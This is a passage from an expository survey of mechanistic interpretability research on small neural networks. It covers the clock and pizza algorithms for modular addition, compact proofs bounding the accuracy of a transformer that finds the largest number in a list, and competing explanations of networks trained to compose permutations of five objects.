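Both algorithms output 1 every time, but the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer is 0.38 with the clock and, with the pizza, only 0.23 for 3 + 5 and 0.08 for 2 + 6. Numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have an average close to the center, where a small error can change its direction completely. The equal-attention network compensated by using several circles. Its accuracy fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and was 91.4% when they kept three.

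Both networks get every sum right, so testing their answers can't tell them apart, but their logits differ. Zhong and colleagues measured "distance irrelevance", which is how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is close to 0 if the logit depends only on the difference and close to 1 if the difference doesn't matter. The equal-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. With only one circle kept in the equal-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained 75%.

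Most of this evidence is about outputs. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of logits because different circuits can produce the same pattern. They also found networks that seemed to lie between the two algorithms. Only 34% of their one-layer networks that learned the task had circular embeddings, so neither algorithm describes the rest.

### The MLP as numerical integration

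Zhong and colleagues checked that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, object that this check, like Nanda and colleagues' analysis, treats the MLP as a black box. A list of the MLP's outputs on all inputs is no shorter than the calculation it is supposed to explain. Their paper sets out to explain the doubling from the weights of equal-attention networks.

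They found that nearly every MLP unit has one main frequency, and that its output phase is twice its input phase φ. The phases are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. Apart from the pizza factor, a unit's contribution to the logit of *c* is therefore a positive weight times ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ). Adding up many such terms is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle, whose height is the curve's value at φ. With infinitely many units, the sum would become an integral:

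$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

To see why, write θ for *w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ. The last cosine on the left becomes cos(2θ − *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which expands to

$$\cos 2\theta\,\cos(w(a+b-c))+\sin 2\theta\,\sin(w(a+b-c))$$

ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ, so the part with sin 2θ cancels over the full circle. The ReLU is zero wherever cos θ is negative, which leaves

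$$\cos(w(a+b-c))\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\,\cos 2\theta\,d\theta=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

If cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) is negative, the ReLU lets through the other half of the circle, and the integral is the same. Multiplying the integral by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| gives the pizza logits.

Yip and colleagues then bounded the error of using a finite number of rectangles. They split ReLU(*x*) into *x*/2 and |*x*|/2. The linear part is easy to handle separately and contributes nothing to the integral. For the absolute-value part, the curve's slope is never more than 2, so at any point in a rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to that unit's phase. Adding up these differences takes one pass through the units and doesn't involve *a*, *b* or *c*, so a single calculation covers every input. A further term accounts for output phases that aren't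 exactly double the input phases.

For the four frequencies in the main network, the bounds were 0.70, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.48, as fractions of the integral's average size. A bound below 1 means the explanation accounts for something. Trying every input showed that the actual errors were 0.05, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03. The bounds are more than ten times larger because they don't account for errors in neighboring rectangles canceling.

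This is weight-based evidence about the part of the network that earlier papers had only tested, but it doesn't prove that the network adds correctly. An error of half the signal could easily give a wrong answer the highest logit, so proving this network's accuracy still requires running all 59 × 59 = 3,481 inputs. Only 100 of 151 networks with different random seeds had matching input and output frequencies in every unit. Among the frequencies of those 100 networks, 82% had actual errors below 0.1, and for these the median bound was 0.40.

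Yip and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the clock formula explained more of the logits' variance (98%) than the pizza formula did (86%). They traced this to a weaker, secondary wave in each unit's weights, usually at twice the unit's main frequency. On its own, this secondary wave adds a negative multiple of cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) to the logits.

The pizza factor is approximately 0.64 + 0.42 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)), so a secondary wave of the right strength cancels most of its variation. In the *p* = 7 example, the factor ranges from 0.22 to 1 for pairs that sum to 1. Subtracting 0.42 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) narrows the range to 0.58 to 0.72. The MLP in these networks still uses the pizza method, but the logits look like the clock method's.

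### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify any whole number from 0 to 90 by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 leaves 13 candidates, and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 then leaves only the number 10.

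A unit with a suitable frequency can respond to a number's remainder. With *p* = 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the unit's response depends on the remainder on division by 6. With *p* = 67 the repetition is no longer exact, but numbers six apart still get similar values. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and several frequencies together identify it.

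This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number needs to grow only logarithmically with *p*. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for *p* = 113 to give a 90% chance that the right answer leads all others by at least 0.6. For a *p* of about a million, 13 are enough. Nanda and colleagues' network has five. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs also grew logarithmically.

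In all these networks, the input to a first-layer MLP unit was close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. Nanda and colleagues had fitted products of waves, but they measured the units after the ReLU, which can turn a sum into products. Replacing the units with fitted waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings.

The shared description is useful, but it is shared partly because it leaves out how the units compute their responses, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labeled a clock and the other a pizza. For the MLP units at one frequency, they collected the inputs to the ReLU over all pairs of numbers. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the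 points filled a disc. Averaging two points on a circle gives such a disc, whereas a pure clock would put all the points on the circle itself. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

If so, the ordinary network also relies on the MLP rather than on multiplication in the attention layer, but the difference in logits that Zhong and colleagues measured remains. The secondary waves show one way the same first step can lead to different logits, although Yip and colleagues found them only in equal-attention networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda and colleagues' account to networks trained on other mathematical groups, and rival accounts exist there too.

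Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, showed that logits can fit the clock formula well even when they come from the pizza formula. They generated a table of logits from the pizza formula, without training a network, and fitted it with waves in *a* + *b* − *c*, the form that the clock predicts. The fit explained 0.81 of the variance. This follows from the formulas, because the pizza factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the clock's share is (2/π)<sup>2</sup> ÷ 1/2, or about 0.81. The same kind of fit explained only 0.57 of the variance in a standard network that they trained for *p* = 31, although they concluded from other checks that this network did not use the pizza.

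Pure pizza logits would not reach the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported. But Yip and colleagues' equal-attention networks reached 98% with an MLP that doubles angles, so a figure of 95% is not enough to show that a network multiplies.

Sager and colleagues recommend two better statistics. One is distance irrelevance, which was at least 0.976 in all their networks. The other is the improvement from adding pizza terms to the clock fit, which was 0.19 for the artificial pizza and at most 0.0012 for the trained networks. But both use only the logits, and a strong enough secondary wave could prevent both from detecting a pizza. Ruling that out would require analyzing the weights as Yip and colleagues did.

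## Finding the largest number: proofs of accuracy from the weights

Yip and colleagues bounded the error of one part of a network, but their bounds were too loose to prove that the network adds correctly. Gross and colleagues used a whole network's weights and an account of its algorithm to prove that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. Their network has the easier task of outputting the largest number in a list of four. There are few enough possible lists to test them all, so we can compare the accuracy each proof guarantees with the network's actual accuracy.

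### The network and its algorithm

Each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64<sup>4</sup> = 16,777,216 possible lists. The network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. It gives its answer at the last position, so the head attends from the last number in the list, which Gross and colleagues call the query. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, about 2% of the total. On average, the networks get 99.92% of all lists right, with about 13,000 errors each.

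The scores in the QK table barely depend on the query. They rise by an average of 1.24 each time the attended number goes up by one, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the OV table, attending to a number raises that number's logit by about 22 more than it raises the other logits on average. The direct path and the positions of the numbers have little effect. So the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it.

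On the list 10, 49, 50, 3, a head with these average values gives 77% of its attention to 50 and 23% to 49, and the logit for 50 is about 12 above the logit for 49. On the list 49, 50, 49, 49, the number 50 gets only 53% of the attention and its logit leads by 1.5, so a small irregularity in the tables could change the answer. The account also fails for numbers from 0 to about 6, because attending to one of them doesn't raise its own logit the most. This matters little, since only 7<sup>4</sup> = 2,401 lists have no number above 6.

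Gross and colleagues found all this empirically. They looked at plots of one network's tables, compared summary statistics across all 151 networks, and ran the networks without the position-dependent part of the attention scores, which left accuracy at 99.93%. That last step is an ablation and has the usual limits of ablations. But none of these results is a premise of the proofs.

### The form of the proofs

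Every theorem in the paper has the same form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,\,t)\sim D}\left[f(l, M(t))\right] \ge b$$

Here *t* is an input, *l* is its correct answer, *M* is the network and *D* is the input distribution. The function *f* scores the network's output, and 𝔼 means the average. In this case, *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all lists are equally likely, so the theorem is that accuracy is at least *b*.

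A proof has two parts. One is a program, called a verifier, that computes a number from a network's weights. The other is a general argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the verifier on a particular network gives *b*. The account of the algorithm guides the verifier's design, but the general argument doesn't depend on the account being right. If the account is wrong, the verifier returns a bound that is true but too low to be useful.

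The theorem therefore holds regardless of how Gross and colleagues found the account. They still needed the designer's list of tokens and had to choose the input distribution.

Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, since the general argument is short and the same for every network. A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but worthless bound. Exhaustive evaluation runs the network on every list and returns the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2<sup>47</sup> operations, or 140 trillion. A compact proof gives a useful bound with fewer operations than exhaustive evaluation.

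The proofs have two gaps, both of which look fixable. The general arguments assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and Gross and colleagues leave the difference to future work. They also only sketch some of the arguments behind the proofs that take the least compute.

### The cubic proof

The best of the compact proofs is called "cubic" because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on a property of attention to infer the network's answers on most lists from its answers on much simpler ones.

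Fix the largest number *m*, the query, and some wrong answer *w*. For each number *x* in the list, let *a<sub>x</sub>* be its attention score, and let *v<sub>x</sub>* be how much attending fully to *x* favors *w* over *m*. Let *d* be how much the direct path favors *w* over *m*. If we ignore positions, the logit of *w* exceeds that of *m* by

$$d+\frac{\sum_x e^{a_x}v_x}{\sum_x e^{a_x}}$$

where the sums run over the four numbers in the list. Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, doesn't change the sign, so the network ranks *m* above *w* exactly when

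$$\sum_x e^{a_x}(v_x+d)<0$$

Each number now contributes its own term, whatever the other numbers are. For example, the total for the list 10, 30, 50, 20 is exactly halfway between the totals for 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. If the network is right about both of these simpler lists, their totals are negative, so the total for the mixed list is negative too and the network must be right about it. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity, and they call a list "pure" if it contains only the largest number, the query and at most one other number.

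Positions complicate the argument because they slightly change the scores and the output. Gross and colleagues therefore assume the worst possible order and the worst possible effect of position. A pure list is then determined by its largest number, its query, its third number and how many copies of the third number it has. This leaves 178,816 cases instead of 16.8 million. The program also computes the token tables only once and looks up their entries, instead of running the whole network each time. In total, it takes about 2<sup>25</sup> operations, or 34 million.

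The bound is 95.31% on average. It leaves about 787,000 lists uncertified, almost 60 times as many as the network gets wrong. The rest are uncertified because the proof excludes every list containing a number that fails the test on pure lists. For example, suppose the largest number is 50, the query is 20, and the two other places hold numbers below 50. There are 3 × 50 × 50 = 7,500 such lists. If 47 of the 50 smaller numbers pass the test, the proof certifies 3 × 47 × 47 = 6,627 lists. It does not certify the other 873, which each contain at least one number that failed, even though the network probably gets some of them right, such as 49, 5, 50, 20.

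### Cheaper proofs and worst-case ablation

A sub-cubic proof can't examine every combination of largest number, query and third number, so it has to treat many third numbers as a group. It helps that attention grows with the size of the number. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attending to a smaller number could typically favor some wrong answer by up to 43. But a number one below the largest gets only about a third as much attention as the largest, which reduces the effect to about 13. For a number four below the largest, the effect is only 0.3. So for numbers well below the largest, the details of the OV table hardly matter.

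The sub-cubic proof therefore picks a gap, usually between 1 and 5, and puts all numbers at least that far below the largest into one group. It combines the group's highest attention score with its most harmful OV effect, even if no single number has both. If the network would still be right, the proof certifies every list whose smaller numbers all come from the group. It counts lists with a number inside the gap as errors.

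Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. If the answer stays right under the worst-case replacement, then no value the part could take on the inputs in question would change it. The result therefore supports a claim about all of those inputs, while an ordinary ablation shows only that the network still works with the replacements somebody tried.

| Proof | Operations | Average bound | Uncertified lists |
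|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive evaluation | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% | 13,000 (all real errors) |
| Cubic | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.31% | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% | 5.0 million |
| Simplified QK table | 2<sup>22</sup> | 67.5% | 5.5 million |
| Simplified direct path | 2<sup>21</sup> | 63.3% | 6.2 million |
| Both simplified | 2<sup>21</sup> | 61.0% | 6.5 million |
| Simplified QK table, cheapest error bound | 2<sup>21</sup> | 31.6% | 11.5 million |
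| Both simplified, cheapest error bounds | 2<sup>21</sup> | 28.3% | 12.0 million |

For a network this small, the proofs in the lower rows need almost as much computation as the sub-cubic one. They are interesting because parts of their computation would grow more slowly with the size of the network, but none of them reduces the work on the OV table. Gross and colleagues know that the head copies, but they found no efficient way to prove it from the separate matrices, so every proof multiplies them out.

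The bounds depend heavily on how carefully a proof combines its worst cases. Suppose one term is about 10 for one query and −10 for another, while a second term is about −10 and 10 for the same two queries. Their sum is about 0 for both queries, but a proof that minimizes the terms separately gets about −20, because it uses a different query for each. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of the query from one term to the other before minimizing. Without that step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. Another variant, which uses a very crude bound on the direct path, certifies only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists, presumably those that repeat one number four times.

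The simplest way to find good gaps takes longer than exhaustive evaluation, though Gross and colleagues think it would be easy to speed up. The operation counts exclude this search because the proof only has to store the gaps and check that they work. "Compact" therefore refers to the computation needed to check a proof, and finding one may take far more.

### How small errors become useless bounds

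The biggest drop in the lower half of the table comes from errors that are actually tiny. The QK table is nearly "rank one", so each entry is close to the product of one number for the query and another for the attended token, and 128 numbers almost reproduce all 4,096 entries. The leading component is about 620 times as large as the next one.

A proof that uses this approximation has to bound the remainder. The QK table is a product of four matrices. Multiplying them out would give the remainder exactly, but the proof is supposed to avoid that much computation, so Gross and colleagues tried several ways to bound the remainder with less. The table gives their results for one network. The last column compares each bound with the change in score from one number to the next, which is about 7 before scaling.

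| Method | Bound on the difference between two scores | Equivalent number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and find the largest difference | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply only some of the matrices, then assume the worst | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | about 400 |

The real error is too small to make the head attend to 49 as much as to 50. With the bound of 97, a proof can't rule out that the head attends to 36 as much as to 50. The last bound rules out nothing, because the gap it allows is wider than the numbers' whole range of 63 steps.

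The reason is cancellation. Each entry of a matrix product here is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have random signs, their sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, times as large as one term, but in the worst case it is 32 times as large. A worst-case bound is therefore too large by a factor of roughly 6 after one multiplication, 32 after two and 181 after three. A tighter proof would have to show that the errors don't all add in the same direction, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why they don't. They call such errors "compounding structureless errors".

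Their remainder had some structure. When they replaced its matrices with random ones that had the same spread of values, the largest difference averaged 1.31, well below the actual 1.85. They suggest that training allows more error for large numbers, because lists with a large maximum tend to have a wider gap between it and the next largest number.

Deeper networks multiply more matrices, so this problem should get worse. In *Compact Proofs*, slides on this work, Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024) list computation that grows exponentially with the number of layers as an open problem. They suggest handling the noise by training it away, sampling it, or settling for heuristic arguments. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) used heuristic arguments on the same task, seeking a reasonable estimate of average performance rather than a guaranteed bound.

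### What the mechanism adds to exhaustive evaluation

For lists of four numbers, exhaustive evaluation is better evidence of accuracy than the cubic proof. It gives the exact accuracy and identifies every error, while the cubic proof is consistent with both 13,000 errors and 787,000. Both methods also support claims about other input distributions, because one can reweight their results for different groups of lists.

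The mechanism does explain the errors. Someone with the complete list of errors might notice that many involve near-ties, but the QK table shows why. It also supports predictions about longer lists, which tests on lists of four can't cover. If a network with the same attention scores received nineteen 49s and one 50, the 50 would get only 15% of the attention, so the network would answer 49.

However, the strongest theorem uses surprisingly little of the account that supplies this explanation. The convexity argument works for any one-layer attention-only transformer. The cubic proof could certify the network just as well if the attention scores followed no regular pattern but happened to favor the largest number in each list. Gross and colleagues say that most of their proofs use little more than knowledge of which quantities vary most. Only the proofs that simplify the QK table really use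 the fact that larger numbers get more attention, and the best of these guarantees 67.5% accuracy. None of the proofs led to a qualitatively new insight about the network.

So a proof of accuracy does not prove the account that inspired it, and the 95% does not measure how far Gross and colleagues have confirmed their algorithm.

### Longer lists

Speed matters more when exhaustive evaluation is impossible. Gross and colleagues trained networks on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the cubic method proved average accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. Exhaustive evaluation for 20 numbers would need about 2<sup>148</sup> operations, or 2<sup>70</sup> times as many as were used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

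Sampling is also fast. Gross and colleagues used it to estimate the model's true accuracy on lists of 20 numbers at 99.5%, which tells us more about average accuracy than the proof does. But the proof, unlike a sample, guarantees that the model is right on every list it certifies, including lists nobody has tested. Those certified lists make up 88% of a set far too large to test in full.

The guarantee weakens for longer lists because a single difficult number is enough to leave a list uncertified. If the input distribution is known, a different kind of proof can avoid this. Suppose that one number in ten contributes +1 to the sum in the convexity argument and all others contribute −1, and ignore the special roles of the largest number and the query. A list of 20 independent numbers then causes an error only if more than half of them are of the bad kind. The cubic method would certify only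 lists with no bad numbers at all, which are 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%, of the total. But for any positive λ, the sum *S* satisfies

$$P(S>0)\le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda S}\right]=\left(0.1e^{\lambda}+0.9e^{-\lambda}\right)^{20}$$

The inequality holds because *e*<sup>λ*S*</sup> is never negative and exceeds 1 whenever *S* is positive. The product form follows from independence. Choosing *e*<sup>λ</sup> = 3 makes the bracket 0.6, so errors occur on at most 0.004% of lists. This is a Chernoff bound, a standard tool from probability theory. For a real network, one would calculate each number's contribution from the token tables and add the bounds for all the wrong answers.

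This is still a proof from the weights, and it gets better as lists get longer. But it depends on the inputs being random. Someone choosing the lists could fill every one with bad numbers, and the 0.004% would no longer apply.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues also want to use compact proofs to grade explanations. They treat understanding a network as being able to compress its behavior. Exhaustive evaluation gives an exact result without compressing anything, while the most compressed program, one that always returns 0, gives no information about the network. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a tight bound with little computation. Gibson and colleagues hope that such a measure could guard against false claims in automated interpretability research, since a proof that passes verification is valid no matter what produced it.

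Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values it treats as arbitrary, which they call its unexplained dimensionality. Exhaustive evaluation treats the network as an arbitrary function from 16.8 million lists to 64 logits each, for a total of about a billion values (2<sup>30</sup>). The cubic proof treats three token tables and two small position tables as arbitrary, for a total of 12,800 values (about 2<sup>14</sup>). Simplifying the QK table reduces the count to about 2<sup>12</sup>. Across the 102 proof strategies they tried, those that left less unexplained tended to produce shorter proofs.

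They also found that a more accurate account leads to better bounds. The same kind of proof tended to give a higher bound when a network's QK table was closer to rank one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising partly because they reward simplicity, which other interpretability methods often neglect.

There are good reasons not to equate short proofs with understanding:

- A proof can be short because of clever mathematics about the architecture. The cubic proof is millions of times cheaper than exhaustive evaluation mainly because of convexity and stored tables, which reveal nothing about what this particular network learned.
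- A bound can be bad although the account is good. The two proofs with a simplified QK table alone use the same approximation, but one guarantees 67.5% and the other 31.6%, because they bound its error differently.
- The count of unexplained values depends on where the proof draws its boxes. The cubic proof leaves 12,800 values unexplained in a network with only 8,320 weights, because it ignores the fact that the tables are products of smaller matrices.
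- Simplicity has several meanings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these can rank explanations differently.

Shorter proofs also tend to give looser bounds. Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds because they were shorter and discarded more information. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. So neither length nor tightness is much use alone. The fairest comparison is between accounts of the same network with proofs of similar length. Researchers have since used verifiers this way to compare rival accounts of networks that multiply elements of a group.

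## Group multiplication: three accounts of the same networks

A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as doing one operation in the set, and each operation can be reversed by one in the set. Additions modulo *p* form a group, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, a group called S5. In S5, unlike in addition, the order matters. If you start from ABCDE and swap the first two places, then the second and third, you get BCADE. The same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE.

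Between 2023 and 2024, three teams trained small networks to combine two rearrangements of five items and published three different accounts of the algorithm the networks learned. Nobody disputed the networks' accuracy, since a computer can test them on all 14,400 pairs (120 × 120) in about two seconds.

The network receives *x* and *y* and has to output *xy*, the result of doing *y* first and then *x*. It has one layer of 128 ReLU units. All the other operations are linear, so the weights reduce to three lists of 120 numbers for each unit, plus a constant for each answer:

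$$\text{logit}(z) = c(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(l_i(x) + r_i(y)\right)$$

The three accounts differ over what pattern these lists follow, and why the pattern gives the right answer.

### Multiplying matrices

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. The 5-by-5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates are one representation of S5. Shuffling leaves the coordinates' average unchanged, and removing the direction in which all five coordinates are equal gives the 4-by-4 matrices of the "standard" representation. The "sign" representation assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Both the standard and sign representations are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller representations.

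In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda propose that the network looks up the matrices for *x* and *y*, multiplies them, and scores each candidate *z* by multiplying the result by the inverse of *z*'s matrix and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects the resulting permutation leaves in place, minus one, so it is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other. The clock algorithm for modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

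The weights fit this account well. In the main network, the standard and sign representations accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance in the input lists and 94% in the output lists. Of the 128 units, 119 used the standard representation, 7 used the sign, and 2 were always off. When Chughtai and colleagues ran the network on every pair, the two traces explained 85% of the variance in the logits. When they removed the part of the activations that matched the standard matrix of *xy*, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.79 of a uniform guess.

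The account is weakest on the middle step, the multiplication. A ReLU unit adds its inputs and outputs zero when the sum is negative, which isn't obviously a way to multiply matrices. In the standard units, the matrix of *xy* explained only 11% of the variance in activations, while the separate matrices of *x* and *y* explained 77% and the remaining 12% was unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues guessed that the 12% was a side effect of multiplying with a single ReLU, and confirmed that removing it did no harm. But they didn't explain how the weights produce the product.

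### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and noticed that the left and right inputs to each unit took only a few distinct values. The reason involves subgroups and their cosets. For example, the 24 rearrangements that leave the first object in place form a subgroup, since combining any two of them gives another. Following or preceding all of them with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that move position 2 to position 1. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the one whose cosets best fitted each unit. For the vast majority of units, the values were almost exactly constant within each coset.

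They illustrate the algorithm with an idealized unit that tests whether *xy* moves position 5 to position 1:

| Position *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left input if *x* moves *k* to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right input if *y* moves position 5 to *k* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose *y* moves position 5 to 2, and *x* moves position 2 to 1. The inputs are −2 and 2, which cancel. If *x* instead moves position 1 to itself, the sum is 2 and the unit is active. The sum is zero exactly when *xy* moves 5 to 1, so a positive activation rules out that move. The sum can also be negative when *xy* does not move 5 to 1. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs other units with the signs reversed to detect those cases. There are 25 possible moves, and knowing which ones *xy* makes identifies *xy*.

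Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. They argue that the logits match the traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that *xy* and *z* share. In the example, that count is the number of objects that *xy* and *z* send to the same place, which equals the trace plus one, so the logits fit both accounts equally well. The output weights support the coset account, because they correlated at 0.81 on average between units for the same coset but at about zero between units that only had related subgroups.

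However, the coset account doesn't explain how large the output weights should be, what the constants *c*(*z*) are for, or why the network's units don't have values such as 4, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −4. A unit with those values would also cancel everywhere it should, but it would barely react when *xy* moves the object to a nearby wrong place.

### One list of numbers for all the units

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found the missing relation between units. In the simplest case, each of the 25 moves has one unit, and all the units use the same five numbers, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>5</sub>, which are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example above. The unit for the move from *j* to *i* has the left input *a<sub>k</sub>* if *x* moves *k* to *i*, and the right input −*a<sub>m</sub>* if *y* moves *j* to *m*. Its output weight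 is −4/5 for every *z* that moves *j* to *i* and 1/5 for every other *z*.

We can now calculate the logits. Let *g* be the rearrangement *x*<sup>−1</sup>*zy*<sup>−1</sup>, which leaves everything in place exactly when *z* = *xy*. Adding up the 25 units gives

$$\text{logit}(z) = C - \sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\left(a_{g(m)} - a_m\right)$$

where *C* is a fifth of the units' total activation and is the same for all *x*, *y* and *z*. For the right answer, *g*(*m*) = *m*, so every term in the sum is zero. For a wrong answer, *g* moves at least one number to the place of a smaller one (if the five numbers differ), so the logit is lower. With the numbers in the example, *C* is 8. The right answer gets 8, and the best wrong answer gets 6.

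This is true for every pair of inputs, because *x* and *y* affect the logit only through *g*. It also requires no matrix multiplication inside the network. The ReLU units compare numbers from a shared list, and the sum of their outputs gives the logit.

The general account uses vectors. The standard matrices act on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix permutes these five. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. The number *a<sub>m</sub>* is the dot product of the *m*th vector with a vector that all the units share. For rearrangements of four objects, the space has three dimensions, and the vectors that Wu and colleagues extracted from one network's weights formed a tetrahedron.

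Both earlier findings follow from this. A unit's input depends only on where a rearrangement sends one vector, so it is constant on cosets. It is also a combination of matrix entries from one representation. Wu and colleagues prove that a single list of weights has both properties if and only if it comes from a ρ-set. Beyond the earlier findings, they describe how the lists fit together within each unit and across units.

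The account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The standard representation has a ρ-set of five vectors and needs 25 units, while the other needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 of the 128 available units.

Wu and colleagues describe how they found this structure, and every step uses the weights. For each unit, they fitted a matrix to each of the three lists. They guessed from Yip and colleagues' work on modular addition that the output matrix would be roughly a multiple of the product of the other two, and found that it was. Each matrix was close to rank one, so they could replace it with a pair of vectors, and the vectors fell into tight clusters that turned out to be ρ-sets. They needed to know which rearrangement each input stands for, and they used a lot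 of existing mathematics about S5, but they did not run the network.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, points out that the correctness of such an algorithm is a theorem, while its use by trained networks is an empirical finding. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since proved part of that finding in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They studied networks with squaring units, trained on a group's complete multiplication table, and showed that in an idealized form of training, each unit almost surely ends up with one irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if the matrices are complex) and rank-one matrices related as Wu and colleagues had observed. But they describe how the units combine only for groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which excludes S5.

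### A bound that is valid even if the account is false

To compare the coset and ρ-set accounts, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier for each, following the approach that Gross and colleagues had used for finding the largest number. Each verifier takes the weights, the group and an account of the network, and its bound must again never exceed the true accuracy:

$$V(\text{weights},\ \text{group},\ \text{account}) \le \text{true accuracy}$$

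This has to hold even for a false account. Otherwise, an account could simply state that the accuracy is 100%. The verifier works in four steps:

1. Use the account to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. Find a lower bound on the idealized network's margin, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds every other.
3. For each pair of inputs, find an upper bound on how much of this margin the differences between the real and idealized networks could remove.
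4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible loss.

If the idealized margin is 2 and the differences between the idealized and real networks could reduce it by at most 1.5, the real network must answer correctly. If they could reduce it by 2.3, the verifier counts the pair as an error, even though the network may well get it right. A false account produces an idealized network that differs greatly from the real one, which lowers the bound.

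In the ρ-set account, the margin is the same for all inputs, so the verifier can find it by running the idealized network once. It first checks that the vectors form ρ-sets and that the units share the numbers they should, because otherwise one run wouldn't be enough.

In the third step, the verifier calculates the real network's hidden activations and the logit of the right answer for all 14,400 pairs. It saves time by bounding the other 119 logits instead of calculating them. The proof is valid, and it uses the weights and an account of the network, but it also runs much of the network on every input. Wu and colleagues derive a looser bound that takes less computation and avoids the pair-by-pair activations.

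They trained 100 networks on S5, with these results:

| Method | Average accuracy bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive evaluation | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, only the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | |
| Cosets | 0% for every network | |

The times don't include constructing the accounts. Wu and colleagues found that clustering the vectors was unreliable, so they ran it several times for each network and kept the account with the best bound. This is legitimate because every bound is valid. They also tried to bound the networks' loss, but the results weren't useful.

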